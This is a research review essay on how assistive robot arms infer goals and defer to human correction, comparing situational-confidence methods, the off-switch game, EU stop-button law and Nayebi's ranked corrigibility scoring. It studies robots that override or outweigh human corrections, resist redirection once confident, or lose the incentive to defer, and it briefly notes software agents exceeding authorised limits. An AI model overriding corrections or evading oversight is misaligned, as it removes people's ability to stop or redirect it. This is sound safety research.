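The conversion needs data from people, so twelve participants each made single, deliberate corrections to a robot arm's height, its distance from the participant or the angle of its cup. The arm followed a fixed path and did not learn from the corrections. The researchers then added features to the robot's model or removed them, so the model could explain a given push in one analysis but not in another. $\hat K$ was significantly higher for explained pushes. The unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have inferred false preferences.

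In the user study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each fault was tested in two tasks, one where the robot had the relevant feature and one where it didn't. When it had the feature, scaling its learning did not significantly change how closely the arm followed the desired path. When it lacked the feature, the robot that scaled its learning stayed significantly closer to the path. People also reported less unintended learning with that robot, but they did not rate it significantly higher for understanding what they wanted or for doing the task their way. Without the feature, the robot could not learn the missing preference and could only avoid learning a wrong one.

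*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to whole demonstrations and named the estimate *situational confidence*. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop. When people were avoiding the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right feature for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the robot had low confidence in every objective in its model.

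The result changed when the person started in a different position, while the arm's start and end points stayed the same. People were again protecting themselves, but some of their paths also happened to stay far from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, so the robot's confidence fell when it combined all 12 demonstrations. The method also produced something like a false alarm when people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, because a single demonstration looked noisy even though this feature was on the robot's list. The mathematically best path drops straight to the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the feature clearly.

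A robot could respond to a low score in different ways. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot handling an object with a person might stop and ask for clarification. For assistive robots, they say it may be appropriate to "simply dismiss human corrections that it cannot explain" and carry on with the task. Someone holding the arm away from a sleeping cat would then have to keep holding it, because the robot would disregard them even after correctly detecting that none of its known goals fit their behaviour.

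### Handing back the joystick

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, drew the opposite conclusion from low confidence. When no known goal explains the joystick input, their robot gives the person full control. It scores each goal by how wasteful the person's route would be if that were the goal:

$$\hat K_\theta = \frac{t\,d}{2(\lambda + \text{excess cost})}$$

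The excess cost is the cost of the route so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing from here, minus the cost of the best route from the start. $t$ is the number of time steps, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the robot's action, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate down. The robot picks the most likely goal, and the person's share of the command is $\min(1, 1/\hat K_\theta)$. After 20 steps with seven dimensions, $td$ is 140. If λ plus the excess cost is 100, $\hat K_\theta$ is 0.7 and the person has full control. If that sum is 14, $\hat K_\theta$ is 5 and the robot's share of the command is 80 percent.

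Zurek and colleagues reproduced the spoon problem on a simulated arm that knew two goals by steering it along the best path to a third goal. The robot's belief in one of the known goals quickly went to 1, so an arbitration rule based on that belief would have left the person with no control. But the confidence scores for both known goals stayed low enough to leave the person in full control.

Eleven people then steered the simulated arm from a keyboard, because the pandemic ruled out a physical robot. The study compared the new method with unassisted control and with a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's blending that helps more as the hand nears the predicted goal. On a listed goal, the new method did about as well as blending. On an unlisted goal and an unlisted pouring task, it took significantly less effort than blending and kept people closer to the intended path. It did about as well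 as unassisted control on those two tasks, as it should when the robot hands back control.

The efficiency measure was misleading on the pouring task. Blending scored better than the other methods on this measure, which the researchers based on the arm's speed along its path. They think blending scored well because it forced people to the wrong goal and stopped them from pouring.

After handing back control, the robot can ask for demonstrations and add the new goal to its list. Five demonstrations per task were enough to reduce people's effort below that of unassisted control. On the two unfamiliar tasks, people gave good ratings only to the robot that had learned from those demonstrations. Before learning, it scored as poorly as the others on understanding them and being useful, even though yielding control made the task easier than blending did.

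*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that works without a list of goals. The robot learns to imitate what the user did in whatever past sessions it has, and trains a separate network to tell real past behaviour from artificially distorted copies. That network's output sets the robot's share of control. If the user's current movement looks unfamiliar, the share falls toward zero, and the robot adds the session to its training data for next time.

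They also show the spoon problem on a physical arm. A blending robot had two known goals, a notepad and a tape measure, but the user wanted to open a drawer near the notepad. The robot inferred with high confidence that the notepad was the goal. The user kept steering toward the drawer, the robot kept pulling back, and the arm got stuck.

In a second study, ten people dropped a lemon into a pan, poured soup and stirred. For the tasks that were new to the robot, Jonnavittula and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of Zurek and colleagues' method. That implementation's confidence stayed close to the maximum the researchers allowed, as if the tasks were familiar, and it slowed people down. This is a serious failure for a method meant to detect unfamiliar tasks, though it may come partly from the cost functions, which the robot had to learn from demonstrations. If a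 learned cost function assigns a low cost to almost any route, almost any route will seem to fit it. With Jonnavittula and colleagues' method, the robot had significantly lower confidence on the new tasks, and nine of the ten participants preferred it.

They also work out what happens if the robot is confident and wrong. Suppose the robot's share cannot exceed $\alpha_{max}$, and the person's push weakens as the arm nears their goal. The arm then settles no farther from the person's goal than

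$$\alpha_{max} \times \text{distance between the person's goal and the robot's}$$

In the second study, the researchers capped the robot's share of control, $\alpha_{max}$, at 0.6 so that people could always influence the arm. If the person wants a spoon 20 centimetres from the mug, the arm can still come to rest 12 centimetres from the spoon, closer to the mug. With the 10 percent share that Fu and colleagues chose for their robot, the distance would be 2 centimetres. Simulations suggest that this bound on the error is pessimistic when the robot is fully convinced. The analysis also shows that the danger is greatest when the new goal is close to an old one but not identical, because a distant goal produces unfamiliar movements and the robot yields.

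### Less help when the goal is unclear

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, base the amount of help on expected reward rather than on a check of whether a known goal fits the person's behaviour. Their system, BRACE, assigns a probability to each listed goal and trains a neural network to decide how control is shared, using all of these probabilities and the surroundings. The training also adjusts how BRACE infers the goal, to improve its decisions about when to help.

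Their first theorem is that the best level of assistance is lower when the goal is more uncertain and higher when obstacles leave less room for error. Uncertainty lowers the value of helping because help toward the wrong goal does harm. Uncertainty made Fern and colleagues' assistant cautious for the same reason.

The proof describes certainty with a number λ between 0 and 1. If there are n possible goals, the true goal has probability $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/n$ and each of the others has probability $(1-\lambda)/n$. With two goals and λ = 0.4, the true goal gets 70 percent. More certainty in this proof therefore always means more probability for the true goal. In the spoon example, the robot becomes more certain of a wrong goal, and its entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) falls from 1 bit to 0.2 over five pushes. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and a robot designed to follow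 it would help more and more with the wrong object.

Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor to targets around obstacles. They succeeded 98.3 percent of the time with BRACE, 92.5 percent with the best competing automatic method and 72.1 percent without assistance. The robot's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clear. In a simulated pick-and-place task with three similar bins and a simulated user, BRACE succeeded 86 percent of the time and two competing methods succeeded 74 and 68 percent. Using the probabilities of all the goals, instead of only the most likely goal, helped most when there were many possible targets, raising success by 13.1 percent in a simulated maze. These are good results for choosing among known targets, but none of the tests included a target the robot did not already know.

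Some of the robot's restraint comes from the designers' preferences, because the training reward subtracts 1.5 times the square of the robot's share and a further amount for helping far from any target. When Farhadi and colleagues removed the penalty on the robot's share, the robot helped too much.

### Three rules for yielding, applied to the spoon

We can use the spoon example to compare an expected-reward rule, the off-switch incentive and a check on fit. As before, grasping the mug is worth +2 if the person wants it and −3 if they don't. For the expected-reward rule, suppose that taking a share α of control to move toward the mug is worth 2α if the person wants the mug and −3α if they don't, minus a penalty of α² for taking control. If $p$ is the robot's probability that the person wants the mug, the best share is $(5p-3)/2$, or zero if that is negative. Δ is the off-switch incentive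 for a perfectly rational person, and the last column is the probability that neither goal explains the pushes.

| Pushes ahead | Belief in the mug | Robot's share, from expected reward | Incentive to wait, Δ | Neither goal fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 22% |
| 3 | 89% | 72% | 0.33 | 57% |
| 4 | 94% | 85% | 0.18 | 85% |
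| 5 | 97% | 92% | 0.09 | 96% |

The expected-reward robot pulls harder toward the mug the longer the person pushes toward the spoon. The off-switch robot's incentive to wait disappears over the same five pushes, and if the person answers wrongly one time in ten, it grasps the mug without asking after the fourth push. A robot that hands over control once the probability of "neither goal fits" passes 50 percent does so at the third push. The designer has to choose both that threshold and the 1 percent starting probability. Bobu and colleagues also calibrated their method by hand, using recorded pushes, and list the lack of an automatic way to do this as a limitation.

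The fit check gives the right answer here, but its reasoning differs from the rationale for deference. A low $\hat K$ means only that the person's actions look random given the objectives the robot knows. The person may want something the robot doesn't know about, or may want the mug and have a tremor. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a poor model of how people act. Zurek and colleagues add that a very unsteady user with a familiar goal may look like someone with a new one.

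Under the off-switch argument, a robot that may have the wrong objective should leave the decision to the person, but it gains nothing by waiting if the person's choices don't depend on what an action is worth. A low score for how well the known goals fit the person's behaviour can occur in either case. It can therefore justify dismissing a push, as Bobu and colleagues suggest for assistive robots, or giving the person joystick control, as Zurek and colleagues do. The designers choose the response, and the robot never calculates that yielding is better for the person.

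Handing over control could also be the wrong response for someone with a tremor, who may need the most help. The studies offer little evidence on this. Farhadi and colleagues screened their participants for neurological disease that could affect movement. Jonnavittula and colleagues ran a remote pilot with one disabled person who uses robot arms daily, but it covered only tasks the robot already knew.

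A designer could bring the fit check into the off-switch calculation by adding "something else" to the list of objectives and making a grasp of the mug worth −3 under it. After three pushes, grasping would be worth −1.07 and waiting for a rational person 0.77, so the robot would wait. After five, the mug would be so unlikely to be the goal that waiting would be worth only 0.08, barely more than switching itself off. Zurek and colleagues' robot does something close to switching itself off. It withdraws because none of its plans seems likely to help, and it places no value on the person's veto. Bobu and colleagues mention a planner that treats both the objective and the confidence as hidden, but they note that solving it is intractable for large, real-world problems. Low confidence in that planner would still mean that the person is erratic, not that an objective is missing.

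These are the answers to the five questions from the off-switch theorem:

| Robot | Plans with the whole belief? | Treats correction as evidence about the objective? | Could outweigh a correction? | Values keeping the person able to correct it? | Copes when its model is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues | No for pushes, which update a single estimate | Only as far as known features explain it | The arm gives way, but can return to its old path | No | Learns fewer false preferences, but not the missing one |
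| Zurek and colleagues | No, likeliest goal only | Yes, and as a sign that the goal is missing | Yes, if a known goal fits well | No | Yes in their own tests, but not in a later study |
| Jonnavittula and colleagues | No, a learned guess at the task | Yes, and it learns new tasks | Partly, with a share of up to 60 percent in one study | No | Usually, but worst when the new goal is near an old one |
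| Farhadi and colleagues | Yes, when setting its share | Yes, among listed goals | Yes, once confident | No, it pays a penalty for taking control | Untested with a missing goal |

None of the four gives up anything to keep the person's input available. In shared control, the robot receives the joystick input however much control it takes, so it can take over without losing information about what the person is trying to do.

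This work has few links to assistance games. Bobu and colleagues' 2018 paper cites "Should Robots Be Obedient?", whose simulations had shown that missing features do harm, but it doesn't cite CIRL or the off-switch game. Their 2020 paper cites CIRL only when setting game theory aside, arguing that people who give demonstrations or corrections usually don't plan around the robot's response. Neither Zurek and colleagues nor Farhadi and colleagues cite any work on assistance games, and Jonnavittula and colleagues don't discuss these games.

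Bobu and colleagues' work has in turn influenced at least one paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, which shares an author with both of their papers and uses their term "situational confidence". In that paper, a robot loses situational confidence when it sees a very unlikely move, and it stops acting. A robot that dismissed the move as noise would carry on.

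## Whether the narrowing to goal inference was healthy

Roboticists took goal inference from assistance games and mostly left out the incentive to accept correction. That division of labour is sensible if something else already keeps the person in charge of the robot, but it dilutes the original idea if people still treat the work as a contribution to safety. The narrowing may also have changed nothing, since robots inferred goals long before CIRL.

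### What the people involved have said

Nobody seems to have argued outright that roboticists were right or wrong to drop the deference rationale. Hadfield-Menell came closest in 2021, telling Filan that assistance games were easy to build into existing systems, but "it's not my claim that implementing those systems directly would reduce x ..." (the risk of a catastrophe for humanity). A system capable enough to pose that risk would have to track kinds of uncertainty that the Bayesian inference of the time could not handle. Hadfield-Menell advised investing heavily in estimating uncertainty about what people want.

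By that standard, a joystick arm without the rationale gives up nothing that Hadfield-Menell, CIRL's lead author, had promised for it. But he also expected assistance games to improve ordinary systems, partly because they assume that people will keep overseeing and adjusting a system after it is in use. Academic researchers usually collect their data, stop, and run a test, whereas people who use a real system keep changing what they want from it. Most robots built on goal inference are designed without the assumption of continued oversight. Javdani and colleagues' arm, for example, plans as though its user will give no further input.

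Dragan, a co-author of the CIRL and off-switch papers, defends goal inference on different grounds, arguing that it makes learning more efficient. In the slides for *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan says a robot should assume, before it has any data, that people have intentions. The robot then only has to learn what a person is pursuing, whereas it would have to learn all of their behaviour if it treated them as a black box. This argument would hold even for a robot that nobody could switch off.

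The slides do include a formula for the probability that a person stops the robot, which treats a stop as a choice between the robot's action and doing nothing. The off-switch game uses the same curve for an error-prone person. Suppose the arm reaches for the mug when it is 70 percent sure that the person wants it, and a correct grasp is worth 2 and a wrong one −3. With $K = 1$, a person who wants the mug stops the arm 12 percent of the time, and a person who wants the bottle stops it 95 percent of the time. One stop therefore lowers the arm's probability that the person wants the mug from 70 to 23 percent. Dragan thus still treats a stop as evidence about the objective, but the formula does not cover the robot's decision about whether to leave the person able to stop it.

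Critics on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, have mostly objected that CIRL itself does not make a robot reliably correctable. If they are right, roboticists who ignored the theory's safety argument lost less by doing so.

### Stops that work whatever the robot believes

The narrowing can be defended on ordinary engineering grounds. In the off-switch game, the robot can bypass the person, and uncertainty gives it a reason not to. An engineer building an arm for a factory or a kitchen can remove that option with a stop button that cuts power to the motors, which works however certain the robot is about the goal. The button stops even an arm that is 99 percent sure the mug is the goal, whose calculated incentive to wait for a perfectly rational person is only 0.03.

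European law is moving towards requiring this explicitly for machines that learn. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out what manufacturers must build in. Several of its requirements bear directly on a robot that is confident and wrong:

| Requirement | Effect on an arm reaching for the wrong object |
|---|---|
| Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command | The arm cannot finish the grasp first because it is nearly there |
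| The emergency stop must work in every operating mode | An assistance mode cannot suspend it |
| Releasing the emergency stop may permit a restart but not cause one | The arm does not resume its reach by itself |
| A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space | Learning cannot extend where the arm goes |
| People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times, to keep it safe | The arm cannot learn its way out of control |

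The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, and replaces a 2006 directive. That directive assumes that a moving machine has a driver, who may ride on it, walk beside it or steer it remotely.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its standard for industrial robots in 2025. A table in the European edition, ISO (2025), links its clauses to the European requirements for normal, operational and emergency stops. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, a normal stop should not make the robot drop its load, and having one should discourage people from using the emergency stop for everyday interruptions. Keeping hold of the load matters when a robot arm is holding a pan of boiling water. The American standards body ANSI says the changes include a test of the maximum force that certain robots can exert and safety requirements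 for robots that collaborate with people.

These protections fit factory robots better than the assistive arms in most shared-control research. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and aids for physically impaired people. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) is a closer match, since it covers robots that assist people physically. It calls for inherently safe design and protective measures. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached a final draft by mid-2026. The Machinery Regulation also exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, which would cover a purpose-built prototype but probably not a commercial arm that a laboratory buys.

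It is also unclear which robots count as "self-evolving", because the regulation's definitions do not include the term. An arm that changes its objective after every push might qualify, but one that only uses a fixed formula to shift probability between a mug and a bottle might not. If it doesn't, its user would still have the ordinary stop, but no guarantee of being able to correct the arm at all times.

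Even with these gaps, a stop button that works regardless of the robot's beliefs is safer than a stop that depends on them, so designers of kitchen robots should keep the button. The theorem assumes that the robot is still unsure, that the objectives it considers include the true one, and that the person answers reliably. At least one of these assumptions tends to fail in the cases where people most need a stop.

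An emergency stop button is not necessarily enough. The European Union requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Giving a robot its own reason to leave people time to object could be one of those other measures, and designers can combine it with a stop button.

The narrowing also had the practical advantage that researchers could test goal inference on people by counting joystick inputs, measuring how far an arm strayed from the intended path and asking people which robot they preferred. They could not test whether an arm would leave its own switch alone if it had no access to the switch. This helps explain the choice of experiments but only partly justifies it, because testing whether an arm stays within the person's reach when it is unsure would need no new hardware.

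### Obeying a stop but not a redirection

A person who stops a robot arm usually wants it to do something else afterwards. Suppose the arm assigns a 99 percent probability to the person wanting the mug. If it updates by Dragan's formula with $K = 1$, that probability falls to 93 percent after the first stop and 61 percent after the second. Grasping the mug has a positive expected value whenever the probability is above 60 percent, so the arm reaches for the mug again both times the person restarts it. After a third stop, it assigns an 84 percent probability to the bottle and reaches for that. If the person wanted the spoon, the arm has stopped all three times it was told to and is now reaching for a second wrong object.

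This arm complied with every stop and learned from each one, but it assigned no value to asking. After the second stop, grasping the mug was worth only 0.04, while waiting for a rational person's answer was worth about 1.2. A robot that made the off-switch calculation would have asked, so here the discarded part of the theory would have helped someone who already had a working stop button. The robot would not have learned about the spoon from this calculation, but it would have stayed still until the person agreed.

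The law protects people's ability to stop a robot more than their ability to redirect it. The requirement that people can always correct a self-evolving machine refers to maintaining its "inherent safety", and an arm that gently and repeatedly delivers the wrong object may be safe in this sense. For mobile machines that drive themselves, the European Union lets a remote supervisor use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, not to give it a different job.

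One requirement, that the movement of a control be "consistent with its effect", might reach further. Read strictly, it would rule out an arm that moves toward the mug while its user pushes the joystick toward the bottle, as several shared-control robots do once they have inferred a goal with high confidence. The drafters probably had levers and pedals in mind, and it is hard to say how an inspector would apply the rule to commands that blend the user's input with the robot's.

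Defenders of the narrowing can reasonably reply that engineers can also secure redirection by design. Fu and colleagues did so by limiting their robot to 10 percent of the blended command, so a user pushing at full strength gets their way whatever goal the robot infers. But someone who can barely move a joystick may need the robot to do most of the work, and a low cap withholds help from those who need it most. For them, a robot that takes a large share of the command but pauses to ask when a mistake would be serious looks more useful than one whose share is always small.

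Hagenow and colleagues, including Losey and Bobu, recommend keeping a human involved in tasks that are under-defined, safety-critical or dependent on human judgement. In those tasks, a person's redirection gives the robot information it could not have worked out itself. The recommendation is in some tension with measuring success mainly by how little the person has to do. The Machinery Regulation contains a similar tension, because it requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene and then to make any unavoidable intervention easy and safe.

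### Faster, remote and learned machines

External stops depend on a person noticing a problem in time. If someone takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 12.5 centimetres before they press the button, and one moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 75 centimetres.

Distance adds delays and lost connections, which the European Union addresses by requiring machines to stop when an expected signal is missing. A remote-controlled machine must halt automatically if the driver loses control of it, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if a regular confirming signal fails to arrive within a set time. A self-driving machine must not operate at all while its supervisory function is inactive. These rules are sound, and they don't depend on any belief about anyone's objective. But they assume that stopping is safe and simple for the machine.

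If someone cuts the power to a two-legged robot, it falls over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. To stop safely, the robot has to move, and its own controller has to carry out that movement. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) treats balance protection and fall recovery as part of motor control. When the same learned controller handles stopping and everything else, whether the robot stops becomes less separate from what it believes. Engineers usually address this with a separate, simpler controller for stopping, which works well as long as a simple controller can keep the robot upright.

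Learned systems also take over deciding when to stop. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift driver who relied on instinct for years before learning to rely on the vehicle's AI to detect people and brake. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise the person and the brake never engages. The system gives no warning and keeps no record of what went wrong.

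Such systems will face some outside checking, because a third party has to assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour comes from machine learning, according to the European Parliament. A component that infers which object someone wants would normally not count as a safety component, so it would not need this assessment. Other safeguards are on hold. A 2026 amendment exempted machinery from the technical duties that the EU's AI Act imposes directly on high-risk systems and moved those duties toward sector-specific rules, according to the French workplace-safety body EUROGIP. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write the AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani object that although manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

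Software agents went beyond their authorised limits in 2026, which is a reason not to assume that external controls will always hold.

All this weakens the argument that a stop button makes the robot's own incentives irrelevant, but it does not show that uncertainty about goals would make the robot accept correction. A policy that turns camera images directly into movements has no explicit belief about the objective, so it cannot calculate an incentive to wait. A robot that moves too fast for a person to press a button also moves too fast for the person to answer a question, unless it plans the pause in advance. Hadfield-Menell's doubt about inference in advanced systems also applies. Because the conditions that make external stops less dependable also make calculated deference less dependable, someone who worries about relying on external stops should want a third option.

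### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi offers one by giving the robot an explicit preference for waiting, ranked above its task. The robot's score is a weighted sum of five parts. This table uses example weights that satisfy Nayebi's conditions for a task worth between −3 and +3, if an irreversible action receives the full penalty for impact:

| Part | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
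| Deference | +1 for waiting for the person, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 15 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the robot leaves it unchanged, as low as −1 if not | 10 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 8 |
| Low impact | 0 for no side effects, as low as −1 for large ones | 7 |
| Task | The value of the result to the person | 1 |

The robot gains 30 points for deference if it waits instead of acting. Truthfulness, impact and the task can together favor acting by at most 16 + 7 + 6 = 29 points, so the robot waits even if it is certain that the grasp is right and that the person will wrongly refuse it. It would also lose up to 10 points for disabling the switch, so it would never be worth doing that to save a fraction of a second. Most robots that infer goals have no equivalent of this penalty for disabling the switch.

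The guarantee weakens gradually if the robot learns the scores imperfectly or plans badly. With the example weights, Nayebi's bound on the chance of a violation in one round is about 2.3 times a combined measure of those errors. A combined error of 0.01 gives a bound of about 2.3 percent.

Nayebi's robot also waits in Garber and colleagues' file-deleting game, where always waiting earned the person and robot less. But the robot can send truthful messages, and the loss disappears if it can tell the person what kind of code it has.

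Asking before every grasp can be better than acting at once even if the person's true goal is only occasionally missing from the arm's list, though in some homes the questions would be intolerable. Suppose the arm is 95 percent sure the person wants the mug, and the person answers wrongly one time in ten. If the arm's model is right, grasping at once is worth 1.75 and asking first is worth about 1.70. If the person wants the spoon, which is not on the list, grasping at once loses 3 and asking first loses only 0.3 on average. Asking every time is therefore better if the true goal is missing in more than about 2 percent of grasps. If the annoyance of each question takes away another 0.1, the threshold rises to about 6 percent. Designers rarely know how often their list of goals is incomplete, but 6 percent does not seem high for an ordinary kitchen.

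Nayebi distinguishes being corrigible from being useful, since a robot can meet the definition of corrigibility and still do its user more harm than good, or be beneficial on average without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the person switches the robot off whenever its action looks worse than stopping, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. A tired user breaks the first assumption, and shutting down an arm that is holding boiling water over someone's lap may break the second.

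The design has other limits for shared control. In the basic game the person can only allow an action or switch the robot off, so the robot's ranked preferences protect the person's ability to stop it but not to redirect it. The robot also scores access to the switch using its own prediction of whether the switch will work. If it wrongly predicts that the person can reach the button, its score does not drop when it moves out of their reach. Ranking removes the most fragile part of the off-switch argument, its dependence on uncertainty about the objective, but the robot still needs an accurate model of its surroundings.

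Nayebi also argues that a single reward for the task cannot produce all of this. The proof covers problems in which the robot can tamper with its reward and the reward rates some catastrophes as good, so it is unsurprising that a reward-maximizing robot misbehaves. The more useful lesson for a robot arm is that a designer who wants people to remain able to stop it can score that directly instead of relying on the robot's uncertainty about the mug.

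### Whether robotics had anything to lose

One possible answer to the whole dispute is that roboticists borrowed a vocabulary from CIRL and had no deference rationale to lose. Goal inference in robotics is older than CIRL. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were inferring an operator's task in the 1970s, and Fern and colleagues had a full hidden-goal assistant years before CIRL. Robotics also had its own ways of leaving people in charge. Hagenow and colleagues describe supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a lower-level machine, and traded control, in which person and machine take turns. Of the 195 recent papers in their survey, 24 use compliance control, which lets a robot give way to physical contact, and 12 use traded control, compared with 22 that infer intent or goals.

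This is mostly right about shared control but less convincing for collaborative robots. The assistance game led Fisac and colleagues' robot to treat the person's actions as teaching, and it gave Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant a reason to leave the person free to work.

The critics ask whether the field missed an opportunity, while the dates bear on whether it lost something it already had. The off-switch calculation was available from 2016, and for an arm choosing among a few objects it takes only a few multiplications per decision. Computing limits explain why Losey and colleagues' seven-joint arm used a single estimate of the person's preferences, but not why no joystick arm with two possible goals ever compared grasping with asking.

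The accusation of dilution depends partly on reputation, and the evidence for that part is thin. A reader who knows CIRL as a safety proposal might assume that the safety argument applies to any robot built on it. But most of the robotics papers make no such claim, and many do not cite the off-switch game. The Center for Human-Compatible AI did publicize some of the Berkeley work to an audience interested in AI safety, which may have encouraged the association. The clearest risk of confusion comes from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, whose successful robot has no reason to wait for a veto. Someone who read only the title would probably expect the opposite, though the paper is not deceptive, because it defines what it means by "corrigible".

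Many of the failures that researchers recorded weaken the critics' case, because the missing rationale would not have prevented them. Javdani and colleagues' feeding arm had the wrong coordinates and no uncertainty about them. In Jonnavittula and colleagues' drawer task and Du and colleagues' block game, the true goal was missing from the robot's list. An incentive that comes from uncertainty might have delayed those two mistakes, but it would have faded as the robot's uncertainty fell. Better lists of goals, a check on whether any of them fits, or a firm limit on the robot's share of control would have helped more.

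That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody ran the studies that would show the rationale's value. Researchers gave their robots few chances to avoid a correction by moving faster or out of reach, so an incentive not to do so could make little difference. Robots that choose their own speed and position in people's homes will have many more such chances.
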